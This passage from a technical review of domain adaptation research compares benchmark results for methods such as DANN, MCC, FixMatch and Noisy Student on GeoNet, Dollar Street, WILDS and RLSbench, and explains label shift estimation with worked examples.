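| MCC | 93 | 83 | 66 | 53 |
| Trained on target labels | 98 | 96 | 83 | 56 |

MCC had a relative gain of 62% on the digits and 32% on each of the Office benchmarks. DANN gained almost nothing on Office-Home and lost 13 points on the brain signals, which have few labeled examples. Lalou and colleagues write that DANN and MCC improve on all datasets, but their own results for brain signals contradict this.

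The procedure is still slightly generous to the methods. For each method, Lalou and colleagues chose the score that produced the highest average target accuracy over all the real datasets, which requires target labels. They also split the data only once for the deep methods, so small differences may be due to chance.

The safest simple methods were those that shift, scale or rotate the features. LinOT, which transforms the source features so that their means and covariances match the target's, raised accuracy from 59% to 82% on newsgroup posts and from 55% to 61% on brain signals. It did not change accuracy on Amazon reviews or phishing websites. Its average gain over eight real datasets was about 6 percentage points, or 3 without the newsgroup posts.

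Simulated data show why no method is best in every case. When the appearance of each class changed, a more flexible matching method called MapOT raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, the same accuracy as training on target labels. When only the class proportions changed, MapOT lowered accuracy from 85% to 57%. A developer who doesn't know which kind of shift the target has can't predict whether MapOT will raise or lower accuracy.

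The label-free scores were also unreliable predictors of target accuracy. The best one, circular validation, adapts a model from source to target, uses the resulting pseudo-labels to adapt back to the source, and checks how many source labels it recovers. Lalou and colleagues found that this score had a correlation of 0.71 with target accuracy, but models that scored close to 1 had true accuracies anywhere between 50% and 100%. For DEV, SND and the average certainty of predictions, the correlation was 0.06 or less.

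Other work is more optimistic. *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that its new scores follow target accuracy closely in most cases, and that automatic tuning with them beat manual tuning for four popular methods. *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?* (2023) proposes another score, partly for deciding when to stop training, since all the methods it tested eventually lost accuracy. However, *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) examined a range of such scores and found difficulties in unsupervised, source-free and test-time adaptation. A score may work well on the benchmarks where its creators tried it, but a developer with a new target has no direct way to check whether it works there.

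### Photographs from the United States and Asia

Style benchmarks don't show whether adaptation helps when the medium stays the same but the places and objects photographed change. *GeoNet* (Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, 2023) uses location data to divide Flickr photographs into those taken in the United States and those taken in Asia. One task is to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and markets, and the other is to recognize 600 kinds of object. Each region has about 69,000 to 187,000 training images per task.

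Kalluri and colleagues applied eight adaptation methods, including DANN, MCC and MemSAC, to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. MemSAC is a recent method that compares each target image with stored source images. The table gives accuracy in percent for the model's first guess.

| Task | Source-only | DANN | Best of eight methods | Target-supervised | Relative gain of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
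| Scenes, USA to Asia | 36.27 | 29.58 | 34.68 | 49.63 | −12% |
| Scenes, Asia to USA | 21.03 | 16.59 | 17.81 | 56.35 | −9% |
| Objects, USA to Asia | 36.98 | 32.88 | 36.71 | 60.37 | −1% |
| Objects, Asia to USA | 40.43 | 38.42 | 40.34 | 56.35 | −1% |

All eight methods scored below the source-only model on all four transfers. On objects, the best methods trailed it by a negligible margin, which was 26 of 9,636 test images for the transfer from the USA to Asia. On scenes, every method lost at least 1.6 points, and most lost several times as much.

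Several of these methods had helped on the Office benchmarks. The next table shows how many points of accuracy each one gained or lost relative to standard training in experiments by Musgrave and colleagues and by Kalluri and colleagues.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | Scenes, USA to Asia | Objects, USA to Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | +6.6 | +7.2 | −6.2 | −1.3 |
| DANN | +5.4 | +3.1 | −6.7 | −4.1 |
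| CDAN | +4.0 | +3.4 | −5.8 | −1.0 |
| MCD | +3.0 | −0.7 | −2.8 | −11.4 |

Part of the contrast comes from tuning, which used target labels for the Office results but not for the geographic ones. But MCC still gained 6 to 8 points on the Office benchmarks when Lalou and colleagues tuned it with a label-free score, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole difference, at least for MCC.

### Context, design and class proportions

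To describe what changes between the regions, Kalluri and colleagues divide an image into a background b and a foreground f, which contains the main objects. They assume that the two are independent once the class y is known. The joint distribution is then a product of three factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(b \mid y)\; p(f \mid y)\; p(y)$$

Context shift is a change in the first factor. Kitchens in the two regions have different walls, floors and furniture, and the American model classified one Asian kitchen as an art studio. Design shift is a change in the second factor. Candles, castles and mailboxes differ in design between the regions, and the model classified an oil lamp as a bouquet even though it had focused on the right part of the image. Prior shift, a change in the third factor, means that class proportions differ. Railway stations and monasteries are more common in the Asian images, and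 baseball stadiums are more common in the American ones.

Independence is a simplification, since rural mailboxes and rural roads tend to occur together. But the division helps explain why methods designed for style changes can work poorly under geographic shift. An encoder can safely ignore the backgrounds in MNIST-M, but stoves and counters help identify a kitchen, so discarding whatever differs between regions may remove evidence the classifier needs. If American images contain nothing like an Asian oil lamp, unlabeled images can show what such lamps look like but not which class they belong to. When class proportions differ between regions, matching the feature distributions makes some errors unavoidable.

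To test how much class proportions matter, Kalluri and colleagues built balanced versions of both tasks, with about 200 to 300 images per class. They then remeasured how much accuracy a model trained only on US images loses on images from Asia.

| Task and version | Accuracy in USA | Accuracy in Asia | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, original | 56.35 | 36.27 | 20.08 |
| Scenes, balanced | 55.52 | 42.60 | 12.92 |
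| Objects, original | 56.35 | 36.98 | 19.37 |
| Objects, balanced | 52.72 | 37.30 | 15.42 |

With equal class proportions, the accuracy drop shrank by about a third for scenes and a fifth for objects, so most of it remained. The drop for objects shrank mainly because the model became less accurate in the United States, while accuracy in Asia rose by only 0.3 points. Balancing also removed about a quarter of the classes and many training images, so the two versions differ in more than class proportions. The balanced test covered only standard training, so it doesn't show how much of the damage done by the adaptation methods came from changed proportions.

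The kinds of object with the largest accuracy losses fit this explanation. Accuracy fell clearly on animals, which look alike in both regions but live in different surroundings, and on equipment such as brooms and sewing machines, whose design varies. It fell least on food, such as bottled water and ice cream. On scenes, adaptation with CDAN left the pattern almost unchanged, and many of the same classes still had large losses.

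### How far the GeoNet result reaches

The adaptation methods may have been at a disadvantage because Kalluri and colleagues took all settings from the original papers, and these settings had often been chosen for Office or DomainNet. Better settings might have turned some of the small losses on objects into gains. But a developer without target labels would probably start from the published settings too, and could suffer the same losses.

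A more serious problem is that the Asian scene images used for training are noisier than those used for testing. The American training images come from an existing dataset with human labels, but that dataset had only about 27,000 images from Asia. Kalluri and colleagues used those 27,000 for testing and collected the Asian training images by searching Flickr for class names in English and six other languages. An image tagged "kitchen" may show a meal or a person. The adaptation methods therefore matched American scenes to a noisy web collection. The noise also lowers the target-supervised bound, because that model was trained on the web tags.

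The object images come from web searches in both regions, and the researchers checked all test images by hand, which makes the comparison on objects more trustworthy. In that comparison, the best methods matched standard training and the weaker ones did worse. Both regions are very broad, and most of the Asian photographs come from Japan, India, Korea, China and Taiwan, so the results may not apply to countries where few people use Flickr.

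Kalluri and colleagues fine-tuned a range of networks on American images alone, without adaptation, including large vision transformers pretrained on 400 million captioned images (CLIP) or 3.6 billion Instagram images (SWAG). Transformers did better than a ResNet of similar size, and pretraining on billions of images raised accuracy in Asia further. But each network was still clearly less accurate there than the same network fine-tuned on Asian labels.

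### Household objects and a modest gain from self-training

An earlier and smaller study, *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2022), shows that adaptation across regions doesn't always fail. The first of its two tasks uses Dollar Street, a set of photographs of everyday objects in people's homes, with 2,930 images from North America and Europe as the source and 8,813 from Africa, Asia and South America as the target, in 58 classes. The second uses GeoYFCC, a set of Flickr images in 68 classes, with about 24,000 from North America as the source and 59,000 from Asia, Australia and South America as the target.

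The table gives accuracy averaged over classes, in percent. The comparison includes two self-training methods, SENTRY and the simpler selective self-training, which trains only on pseudo-labels in which the model is at least 90% confident.

| Method | Dollar Street | GeoYFCC |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 54.66 | 42.88 |
| MMD | 55.77 | 43.53 |
| DANN | 54.80 | 42.64 |
| SENTRY | 55.73 | 42.58 |
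| Selective self-training | 58.71 | 45.22 |
| Target-supervised | 67.73 | 56.78 |

MMD, DANN and SENTRY stayed within about a point of standard training. Selective self-training gained 4.1 points on Dollar Street and 2.3 on GeoYFCC (31% and 17% in relative terms). Prabhu and colleagues ran each Dollar Street experiment three times, and the gain there is much larger than the variation between runs.

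The pseudo-labels may not account for the whole gain. Selective self-training also used a modified final layer and balanced the pseudo-labels across classes, and the source-only model had neither. These two changes are probably not enough to explain the gain on their own, because SENTRY had both and gained only 1.1 points on Dollar Street and nothing on GeoYFCC. A source-only model with the same final layer would have shown how much they contributed.

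The remaining errors resemble those in GeoNet. In Dollar Street, most toothbrushes in the source images are in bathrooms, while those in the target images appear against many kinds of wall and even on roofs. The mix of objects within a class also changes. "Cleaning equipment" includes brooms, mops and vacuum cleaners, and brooms make up a much larger share in the target. Prabhu and colleagues clustered the images of each class and measured how much the mix of clusters differed between regions. Among the 40 Dollar Street classes with the largest changes, the size of the change correlated at 0.44 with how far the self-trained model fell short of the target-supervised one. The correlation on GeoYFCC was 0.39. These correlations are moderate, and they depend on clusters from a network trained on ImageNet, because the images had no separate labels for objects within a class, such as brooms and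 vacuum cleaners.

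## Results on the eight WILDS tasks with unlabeled data

GeoNet and Dollar Street contain ordinary photographs of scenes and objects. The extended WILDS benchmark covers a wider range of data, including tissue slides, satellite images, molecules and text. Developers meet its shifts when they move a model to a new hospital, country or group of users. Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. They left out code completion, where the code itself supplies every label, and a task on images of genetically altered cells, for which unlabeled data are rarely available.

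| Task | Change from source to target | Unlabeled data in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor patches | New hospital | 600,000 patches from the target hospital |
| Land use in satellite images | Years before 2013 to years after 2016 | 173,000 images from the target years |
| Animals on wildlife cameras | New cameras | 819,000 images from 3,215 other cameras |
| Wealth of African villages from satellite images | New countries | 55,000 images from the target countries |
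| Wheat heads in field photographs | Europe to North America and Australia | 9,000 images from the target regions |
| Activity of molecules in 128 biological tests | New core structures | 517,000 molecules with target structures |
| Toxic online comments | None, but scored on the worst demographic group | 1,552,000 more comments |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | New reviewers | 269,000 reviews by the target reviewers |

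Sagawa and colleagues used unlabeled target data where they were available. The wildlife camera and comment tasks had none, so they used unlabeled images from extra cameras and extra unlabeled comments. Each task used only one kind of unlabeled data, and the experiments used about 4 million of the 14.5 million unlabeled examples.

For each method and task, the study tried ten random hyperparameter settings, chose the one with the highest accuracy on labeled validation domains (for wheat, fields in Japan, China and Sudan), and repeated it 3 to 10 times. The study took more than 600 training runs. Methods that use unlabeled data processed about twice as many batches as standard training, and SwAV pretraining took another three days on four processors for each dataset. The extra computation favors adaptation, so it cannot explain the cases where adaptation did worse than standard training.

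### Gains, ties and losses

Several tasks are scored on the data where the model does worst. The land-use score is accuracy in the worst of five regions, the comment score is accuracy in the worst of 16 groups, and the review score is accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. The wealth score is the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth, computed separately for urban and rural areas, with the lower value reported. The wheat score is detection accuracy averaged over recording sessions. The molecule score is average precision, which is high when the model ranks active molecules above inactive ones.

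The table gives target results, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The last column shows results when Sagawa and colleagues trained with the true labels of the "unlabeled" data, which was possible for four tasks. In the camera and comment tasks, those labeled examples are not target data, so the column is not strictly a bound on what training with target labels could achieve.

| Task | Standard training | Best method with unlabeled data | With true labels |
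|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor patches | 82.0 (7.4) | SwAV, 91.4 (2.0) | n/a |
| Land use | 34.8 (1.5) | Noisy Student, 37.8 (0.6) | 58.7 (1.4) |
| Wildlife cameras | 32.2 (1.2) | Noisy Student, 32.1 (0.7) | 44.0 (2.3) |
| Village wealth | 0.49 (0.06) | SwAV, 0.45 (0.05) | n/a |
| Wheat heads | 50.5 (1.7) | Noisy Student, 49.3 (3.7) | n/a |
| Molecules | 28.3 (0.1) | Noisy Student, 27.5 (0.1) | n/a |
| Toxic comments | 66.6 (1.6) | Pseudo-Label, 66.9 (2.6) | 69.4 (0.6) |
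| Reviews | 54.2 (0.8) | Masked language modeling, 53.9 (0.7) | 56.4 (0.8) |

Masked language modeling is self-supervised pretraining for text. It hides some of the words and trains the network to fill them in.

Even this table makes adaptation look better than it would in practice, because it reports the best of up to six methods, chosen after seeing the test results. A developer would have to choose one beforehand. Across all tasks, adaptation methods scored higher than standard training in only five of 35 comparisons.

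Some of the other 30 are ties rather than losses. In the next table, a difference counts as clear if it is at least twice its standard error. The standard errors are calculated assuming ten runs per method for the tumor patches, five for village wealth and comments, and three for the rest.

| Task | Clearly better than standard training | No clear difference | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor patches | SwAV | Noisy Student, CORAL | DANN, Pseudo-Label, FixMatch |
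| Land use | Noisy Student | SwAV, CORAL, DANN, Pseudo-Label, FixMatch | None |
| Wildlife cameras | None | Noisy Student, DANN, FixMatch | CORAL, Pseudo-Label, SwAV |
| Village wealth | None | SwAV, Noisy Student | CORAL, DANN, FixMatch |
| Wheat heads | None | Noisy Student | Pseudo-Label |
| Molecules | None | None | CORAL, DANN, Pseudo-Label, Noisy Student |
| Toxic comments | None | Pseudo-Label, masked language modeling | None |
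| Reviews | None | CORAL, DANN, masked language modeling | Pseudo-Label |

That makes 2 clear gains, 18 ties and 15 clear losses. With so few runs the rule is rough, and chance alone would make a couple of the 35 comparisons look like clear gains or losses. Noisy Student's 4.7-point gain on the tumor patches just misses the threshold, but Sagawa and colleagues count it as an improvement, along with SwAV's 1.5-point gain on land use. Still, adaptation would not be a success overall under any reasonable rule.

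On the tumor task, a developer who checked only the three source hospitals would have taken FixMatch and Pseudo-Label for small improvements over standard training. Both methods reached 91.3% on held-out patches from those hospitals, compared with 90.6% for standard training. At the new hospital they reached 71.0% and 67.7%, which is 11 and 14 points less than standard training.

Results at the new hospital also vary widely between runs. The WILDS *Get started* guide therefore advises against using the tumor data as the only dataset for trying out new methods. SwAV reduced the standard deviation from 7.4 points to 2.0, and Noisy Student reduced it to 1.7. This is a benefit in itself, since a hospital would normally install one trained model, not an average of ten.

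### The same code on photographs and sketches

To test whether faulty code caused the poor results on WILDS, Sagawa and colleagues ran the same implementations on DomainNet, with photographs as the source and sketches as the target. The table compares the results with those on the three image classification tasks in WILDS.

| Method | Photographs to sketches | Tumor patches | Land use | Wildlife cameras |
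|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no augmentation | 34.9 | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| Standard training | 35.9 | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 33.6 | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 39.4 | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 36.1 | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 50.2 | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 39.7 | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 38.2 | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |

FixMatch gained 14.3 points on the sketches but none on the WILDS tasks, so a programming error is unlikely to explain its failure on WILDS. DANN's 39.4% on the sketches is also close to the 40.0% that an earlier study reported for the same pair of domains. The sketch results are weaker evidence that CORAL, the other feature-matching method, was implemented correctly, because it lost accuracy there too. Pseudo-Label gained only 0.2 points on the sketches, less than the variation between runs, and scored 4.5 points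 below an earlier implementation.

Sagawa and colleagues also tuned the methods differently on the two benchmarks. On DomainNet, they followed common practice and chose settings by accuracy on labeled sketches from the target domain, whereas on WILDS they used validation domains. DANN's 3.5-point gain on DomainNet could easily depend on this, since Musgrave and colleagues found that DANN lost 5.5 points on average when they chose settings with a label-free score instead of target labels. FixMatch's gain is much larger, and tuning probably accounts for only part of it. The DomainNet control also covers only one pair of domains.

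### Augmentation and staining

One of several explanations Sagawa and colleagues offer for the pattern is that the successful methods, Noisy Student and SwAV, rely on augmentation, and that random color changes happen to resemble differences in staining between hospitals. Consistent with this, augmentation alone raised the score of standard training by 11.2 points on the tumor patches, but by only 1.1 on land use and 1.6 on the wildlife cameras, and it made no difference to predictions of village wealth. On the four tasks without augmentation (wheat, molecules, comments and reviews), none of the 12 comparisons showed a clear gain.

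Suitable augmentation is not enough, however, because FixMatch used the same color changes on the same tumor patches and scored well below standard training. The gain from unlabeled data also does not simply follow the gain from augmentation. Noisy Student added 3 points on land use, where augmentation had done little. Sagawa and colleagues did not run Noisy Student and SwAV on the tumor patches without the color changes, which would have tested the role of augmentation directly.

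Some of SwAV's 9.4-point gain on the tumor patches could come from pretraining itself rather than from using slides from the new hospital. The networks for this task started from random weights, so SwAV was the only method that pretrained its network before training on labels. For the wildlife and land-use tasks, every method started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. A comparison with a network pretrained on ImageNet, or on the 1.8 million unlabeled patches from the source hospitals, would have separated the two effects.

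The gain also depends on the baseline. Qu and Xie reached 90.5% without unlabeled data by specifically varying the stain colors, less than a point below SwAV's 91.4%.

### How often to renew pseudo-labels

FixMatch updates its pseudo-labels in every batch, while Noisy Student updates them only after a teacher model has finished training. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that frequent updates hurt performance, because Noisy Student did better on all four tasks where they ran both methods, including by 15.7 points on the tumor patches and 5.7 on land use.

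The paper's own control experiment is evidence against this as a general rule. FixMatch, with the same schedule of pseudo-label updates, beat Noisy Student by 10.5 points on the sketches. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of timing, because Noisy Student also trains several networks in sequence, randomly switches off features and has no confidence threshold.

The quality of the first pseudo-labels may matter more than how often they change. *Okapi* (2022) repeated some of the experiments with ConvNeXt, a newer image network, in place of the original study's ResNets. It also tested a new method, also called Okapi, which matches images from different domains that have similar features and trains the network to bring those features closer together. The method first discards images whose domain is too easy to recognize, since they are unlikely to have a good match in another domain.

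| Method | Wildlife cameras, ResNet | Wildlife cameras, ConvNeXt | Village wealth, ResNet | Village wealth, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 32.2 | 33.3 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 35.2 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Okapi | n/a | 36.1 | n/a | 0.55 |

With the newer network, FixMatch went from slightly below standard training on the wildlife cameras to 1.9 points above it, and the difference is large compared with the spread over three runs. FixMatch still renewed its labels in every batch. A better starting network probably makes fewer early mistakes, which would fit the theory that self-training needs a fairly accurate start. But the re-run also differed from the original in other ways, so this is only a likely explanation. Okapi's gain of 0.9 points over FixMatch is within the noise.

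### Images from other cameras

Sagawa and colleagues point out that the unlabeled images in the wildlife task come from neither the source cameras nor the target cameras. FixMatch was designed for labeled and unlabeled images from the same distribution, so it might fail when the unlabeled and test images both come from unfamiliar places.

When Sagawa and colleagues labeled the images from other cameras with the correct species, macro F1 rose from 32.2 to 44.0. Those images therefore contain a lot of information useful for the target cameras, which the methods failed to extract without labels. However, the model with true labels also had the advantages of training for twice as long and skipping 108,452 images (13% of the collection) of species that do not occur in the labeled training and test sets. Self-training can only give such an image a wrong label, and Noisy Student, which has no confidence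 threshold, trains on all of them.

Having unlabeled target data also does not guarantee a gain. The wealth, wheat and molecule tasks all had it, and no method clearly improved on any of them. In the ConvNeXt results, FixMatch and Okapi improved on the wildlife cameras without any images from the target cameras. The lack of target data therefore does not explain the failure on that task, though it may have made the task harder.

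### Wealth, wheat and molecules

Most adaptation methods were developed for sorting photographs into classes. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that these methods do not carry over well to predicting village wealth, which is regression (the answer is a number), or to finding wheat heads, which is detection (the answer is a set of boxes).

In classification, FixMatch trains only on unlabeled examples where the model gives one class a high probability. A single predicted number has no such probability, so the regression version trains on every unlabeled image and penalizes the squared difference between the predictions for the weakly and strongly augmented copies. A network can also reduce this penalty by predicting similar wealth for all villages, which makes it worse at telling richer villages from poorer ones. FixMatch's correlation was 0.19 below that of standard training with the old network,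 and the better new network did not narrow the gap.

The results in the source countries support this explanation. Standard training reached a correlation of 0.66 there, compared with 0.54 for FixMatch and CORAL and 0.50 for DANN. The three other methods did worse even where nothing had shifted, which suggests that they interfered with learning the task.

SwAV learns features without reference to the final task, so it should have helped if regression were the only problem. Instead it scored 0.45 against 0.49, a drop within the noise. The satellite images may be part of the reason, because they record several bands of light besides the visible ones, and augmentation and contrastive pretraining are much better developed for ordinary color photographs.

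The benchmark used no data augmentation on the wheat task, which ruled out FixMatch and SwAV. This also removed most of the noise that lets a Noisy Student model correct its teacher's mistakes, and Noisy Student tied with standard training. Pseudo-Label scored 7.8 points below standard training. Standard training left a lot of room for improvement, scoring 77.8 on European fields but only 50.5 on fields in North America and Australia.

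All four methods also clearly lost to standard training at predicting whether a molecule is active in a test, by margins from 0.8 points for Noisy Student to 8.6 for Pseudo-Label. This is a classification task, so regression and detection don't explain all the losses. It also had no augmentation. Sagawa and colleagues note that chemists may have chosen which molecules to test in ways that nobody recorded, so the labeled and unlabeled molecules could differ by more than their core structures.

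### Comments and reviews

The text tasks differ from adaptation to a new domain. The labeled and unlabeled comments come from the same collection of comments on online articles, and 92% of the unlabeled ones respond to the same articles as the labeled ones. The model's accuracy is 89.8% on average but only 66.6% on its worst group, and more comments of the same kind may not narrow that gap.

Adding true labels for all 1.55 million extra comments, nearly six times as many as in the original training set, raised worst-group accuracy by only 2.8 points, so even perfect pseudo-labels could not have been expected to do much better. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this is because the score measures performance on small groups, which large datasets do not automatically help. That explanation fits the evidence well here.

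On the review task, labels for 269,000 reviews by the target reviewers raised the score from 54.2% to 56.4%, while labels for 2.9 million reviews by other people raised it to only 54.7%. A reviewer's text alone contains little information about how that person converts an opinion into a star rating.

Sagawa and colleagues also suggest that further pretraining failed because their language model, DistilBERT, had already been trained on text similar to comments and reviews. Earlier successes with such pretraining used text less like the model's original training data, such as biomedical papers. Sagawa and colleagues did not test this explanation on WILDS.

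*Okapi* reports 69.7% on the worst comment group, compared with 68.5% for its own standard training baseline. It calls the difference significant, but the difference is smaller than its standard error, since each result has a standard deviation of about 2 points over five runs. The paper's baseline was also 1.9 points above the original baseline, which used the same network and settings. That gap gives an idea of how much these scores vary by chance.

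### What the study may have missed

Some of the study's choices put adaptation at a disadvantage. Ten random settings cover the options for standard training better than those for DANN, because standard training mainly needs a learning rate, while DANN has several learning rates, a penalty weight and a ratio of unlabeled to labeled data. Sagawa and colleagues did not tune the pretraining step of SwAV or masked language modeling because it would have taken too much compute. They used classic versions of feature matching instead of newer ones, and treated all source domains as one group, although the data record which camera or country each image came from. The networks were small even for 2021, with DenseNet-121 for the tumor and land-use tasks and ResNet-50 for the wildlife cameras.

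*Improving Baselines in the Wild* found that minor changes to the training settings gave standard training relatively large gains, mainly on the land-use task. Noisy Student's 3-point gain on that task might therefore shrink against a better-tuned baseline. The same paper found only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on the wildlife-camera task, so choosing settings by their scores on the validation cameras is unreliable for every method.

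### Later results

The labeled data and metrics in WILDS stayed the same when the unlabeled data was added, so later scores remain comparable with earlier ones. Qu and Xie have the best documented improvement with the original networks. Their combination of pretraining and targeted augmentation scored 94.9% on the tumor patches and 36.9 on the wildlife cameras, by their account 1.1 and 0.9 points above the previous best results.

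Bigger networks have brought larger gains on the wildlife camera task. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, an unofficial collection of published scores, lists 41.4 for standard training with a large vision transformer and 46 for FLYP, a different way of fine-tuning such a network. Both scores date from 2022 and are well above Okapi's 36.1. For the tumor patches, the top entry in Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* is a self-supervised vision transformer, with 95.4% in 2024. That entry needs checking against the original paper because it also lists the classifier as DenseNet-121, a different kind of network.

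## When class or group proportions change

The adaptation methods described so far can fail without any sign in the unlabeled data. Label shift is an easier case because each class looks the same in source and target, and only the class proportions change. The labeled source data show what each class looks like, so unlabeled target data are enough to determine the new proportions.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease. The following January, the classifier flags 5% of patients. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, it must have become more common. But the true rate is probably not 5%, because the classifier makes mistakes. Black-box shift estimation corrects for these mistakes using only the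 classifier's predictions.

### Estimating the new proportions

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positive cases and 20% of negative cases in held-out source data. Under label shift, these two rates stay the same in the target, because a prediction depends only on the input and each class has the same distribution of inputs as before. If a share t of the target cases is positive, the classifier flags 0.9t + 0.2(1 − t) of all cases. In the target it flags 34%, so

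$$t = \frac{0.34 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = 20\%$$

Epidemiologists had used a forerunner of this calculation in the 1960s. With more than two classes, it becomes a system of linear equations, Cw = μ. The entry C<sub>ij</sub> is the share of source examples that the classifier puts in class i and that truly belong to class j. The vector μ contains the shares of target examples that the classifier puts in each class, and each weight w<sub>j</sub> is the target share of class j divided by its source share. If half of the source cases are positive, the example becomes

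$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.10 \\ 0.05 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_+ \\ w_- \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.34 \\ 0.66 \end{pmatrix}$$

The solution is w<sub>+</sub> = 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 and w<sub>−</sub> = 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. The developer then retrains the model, weighting each positive source example by 0.4 and each negative one by 1.6, so that the weighted source data have the target's class proportions.

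One can also keep the trained model, multiply each class probability it outputs by that class's weight, and rescale the results to sum to 1. If the model gives a patient a 70% probability of disease, the adjusted probability is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.48), or 37%, and the prediction changes from positive to negative.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones as both samples grow, under two further conditions. Every class in the target must occur in the source, and the classifier's predictions must distinguish the classes, if only weakly. A classifier that flags 60% of positive cases and 50% of negative cases meets the second condition. But the divisor is then 0.10 instead of 0.70, so a one-point error in the flagged share moves the estimate by 10 points instead of 1.4.

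The result depends on the assumption that each class looks the same in the source and target data. Suppose a different scanner makes the classifier flag 30% of negative cases at the new hospital. If 20% of patients there are positive, the classifier flags 42% of all patients, and the formula estimates that 31% are positive. The error can't be detected from the flagged share alone, since any value between 20% and 90% fits some proportion of positives. Lipton and colleagues therefore suggest also weighting the source examples and comparing their features with those of the target examples. A mismatch is evidence against label shift, but a match does not prove it, because other kinds of shift can produce the same unlabeled data.

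Their own experiments, on digits and small photographs, changed the class proportions by resampling. This guarantees label shift, so the improved accuracy they found does not show how well the method works when the appearance of the images changes too.

### When appearance changes as well

Class proportions rarely change alone. As *RLSbench* points out, the share of positive cases during the COVID-19 epidemic changed along with treatments, patients' ages and the virus. In GeoNet, too, most of the drop in accuracy remained after the researchers balanced the classes.

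To measure the combined effect, Garg and colleagues took 56 pairs of source and target data from 14 datasets: 11 of images, two of tabular data and one of online comments. They resampled each target to produce five degrees of change in class proportions, from none to severe, with two random draws of each. They then compared 13 adaptation methods on the resulting 560 pairs, without using target labels for tuning.

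When class proportions changed little or not at all, the methods often beat standard training. Under the most severe change, every method except Noisy Student did worse than standard training on the image data. The theory of feature matching predicts this for DANN, but *RLSbench* found the same weakness in self-training with FixMatch.

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections, resampling and reweighting, to each method:

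1. Sample the source data so that every class is equally common.
2. Before each pass through the data, sample the target data in the same way, using the current model's pseudo-labels as classes.
3. Train on the two balanced samples with the chosen adaptation method.
4. After training, estimate the target's class proportions with a variant of black-box shift estimation, and adjust the model's output probabilities.

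The reported gains from the corrections were often 2 to 10 points when proportions changed a lot, but the corrections changed accuracy by less than half a point when proportions stayed the same. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all five degrees of change, so its gains are smaller. CDANN is a version of DANN whose domain head also receives the class predictions. Standard training gets only the output adjustment.

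| Method | Images | Images, corrected | Comments | Comments, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.9 | 69.0 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| DANN | 70.9 | 71.8 | 86.6 | 88.8 |
| CDANN | 71.4 | 72.3 | 86.9 | 88.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | n/a | n/a | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| FixMatch | 73.4 | 74.1 | n/a | n/a |
| Noisy Student | 69.7 | 69.6 | n/a | n/a |

On the comments, adjusting the output of standard training improved results by 2.3 points, and none of the fully corrected adaptation methods did better. Unlabeled data helped there by revealing the class proportions rather than by improving the features. Results on the tabular datasets were similar. With corrections, CDANN reached 80.4% at predicting income and 59.9% at predicting hospital readmission, compared with 80.0% and 59.0% for standard training with adjusted output.

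On the image datasets, FixMatch has the largest average gain, but about two thirds of it comes from three of the eleven datasets, VisDA, DomainNet and Office-Home, in which the medium changes. The output adjustment lowered the accuracy of standard training by 1.3 to 2.3 points on each of these three datasets and raised it on the other eight. This is consistent with the estimated proportions becoming unreliable when a class looks very different in the target.

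Resampling can also lower accuracy. On the satellite images of land use, standard training reached 69.0% and CDANN 60.8%. Adjusting CDANN's output raised its accuracy to 61.9%, but also resampling the data lowered it to 55.2%, possibly because balancing by pseudo-label repeats the few images that the model assigns to a rare class, whether or not they belong there.

On the tumor patches, DANN and FixMatch beat standard training by more than 9 points even without corrections, whereas both did worse than it in the earlier experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. The two findings are hard to compare directly because *RLSbench* averages over the source hospitals and two new ones, and results on these patches vary widely between runs.

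Access to target labels would also have made all the methods look better. When Garg and colleagues chose the stopping point by target accuracy instead of source accuracy, results rose by about 2 points on image data and 8 points on tabular data.

### Importance-weighted feature matching

An older method, importance-weighted DANN, builds the class weights w into feature matching. It estimates the weights after every pass through the data and applies them to the source examples in both the classification loss and the domain loss. In the earlier example, with 50% positive cases in the source and 80% in the target, the correct weights are 1.6 for positives and 0.4 for negatives. The weighted source then also has 80% positives, so its features can match the target's without forcing any errors.

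In *RLSbench*, the weights made almost no difference on average. On the images, DANN's accuracy was 70.8% with the weights and 70.9% without them, and CDANN's was 71.5% with them and 71.4% without. The weights helped somewhat when proportions changed a lot, but the weighted methods were still often less accurate than standard training.

Garg and colleagues cite earlier findings that weighting examples has little effect on large networks trained for many passes. Such a network can fit every training example, and an example it already classifies correctly with high confidence adds almost nothing to the loss, whatever its weight. Retraining with black-box weights has the same problem, which is a reason to adjust the trained model's output instead.

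### Hidden groups

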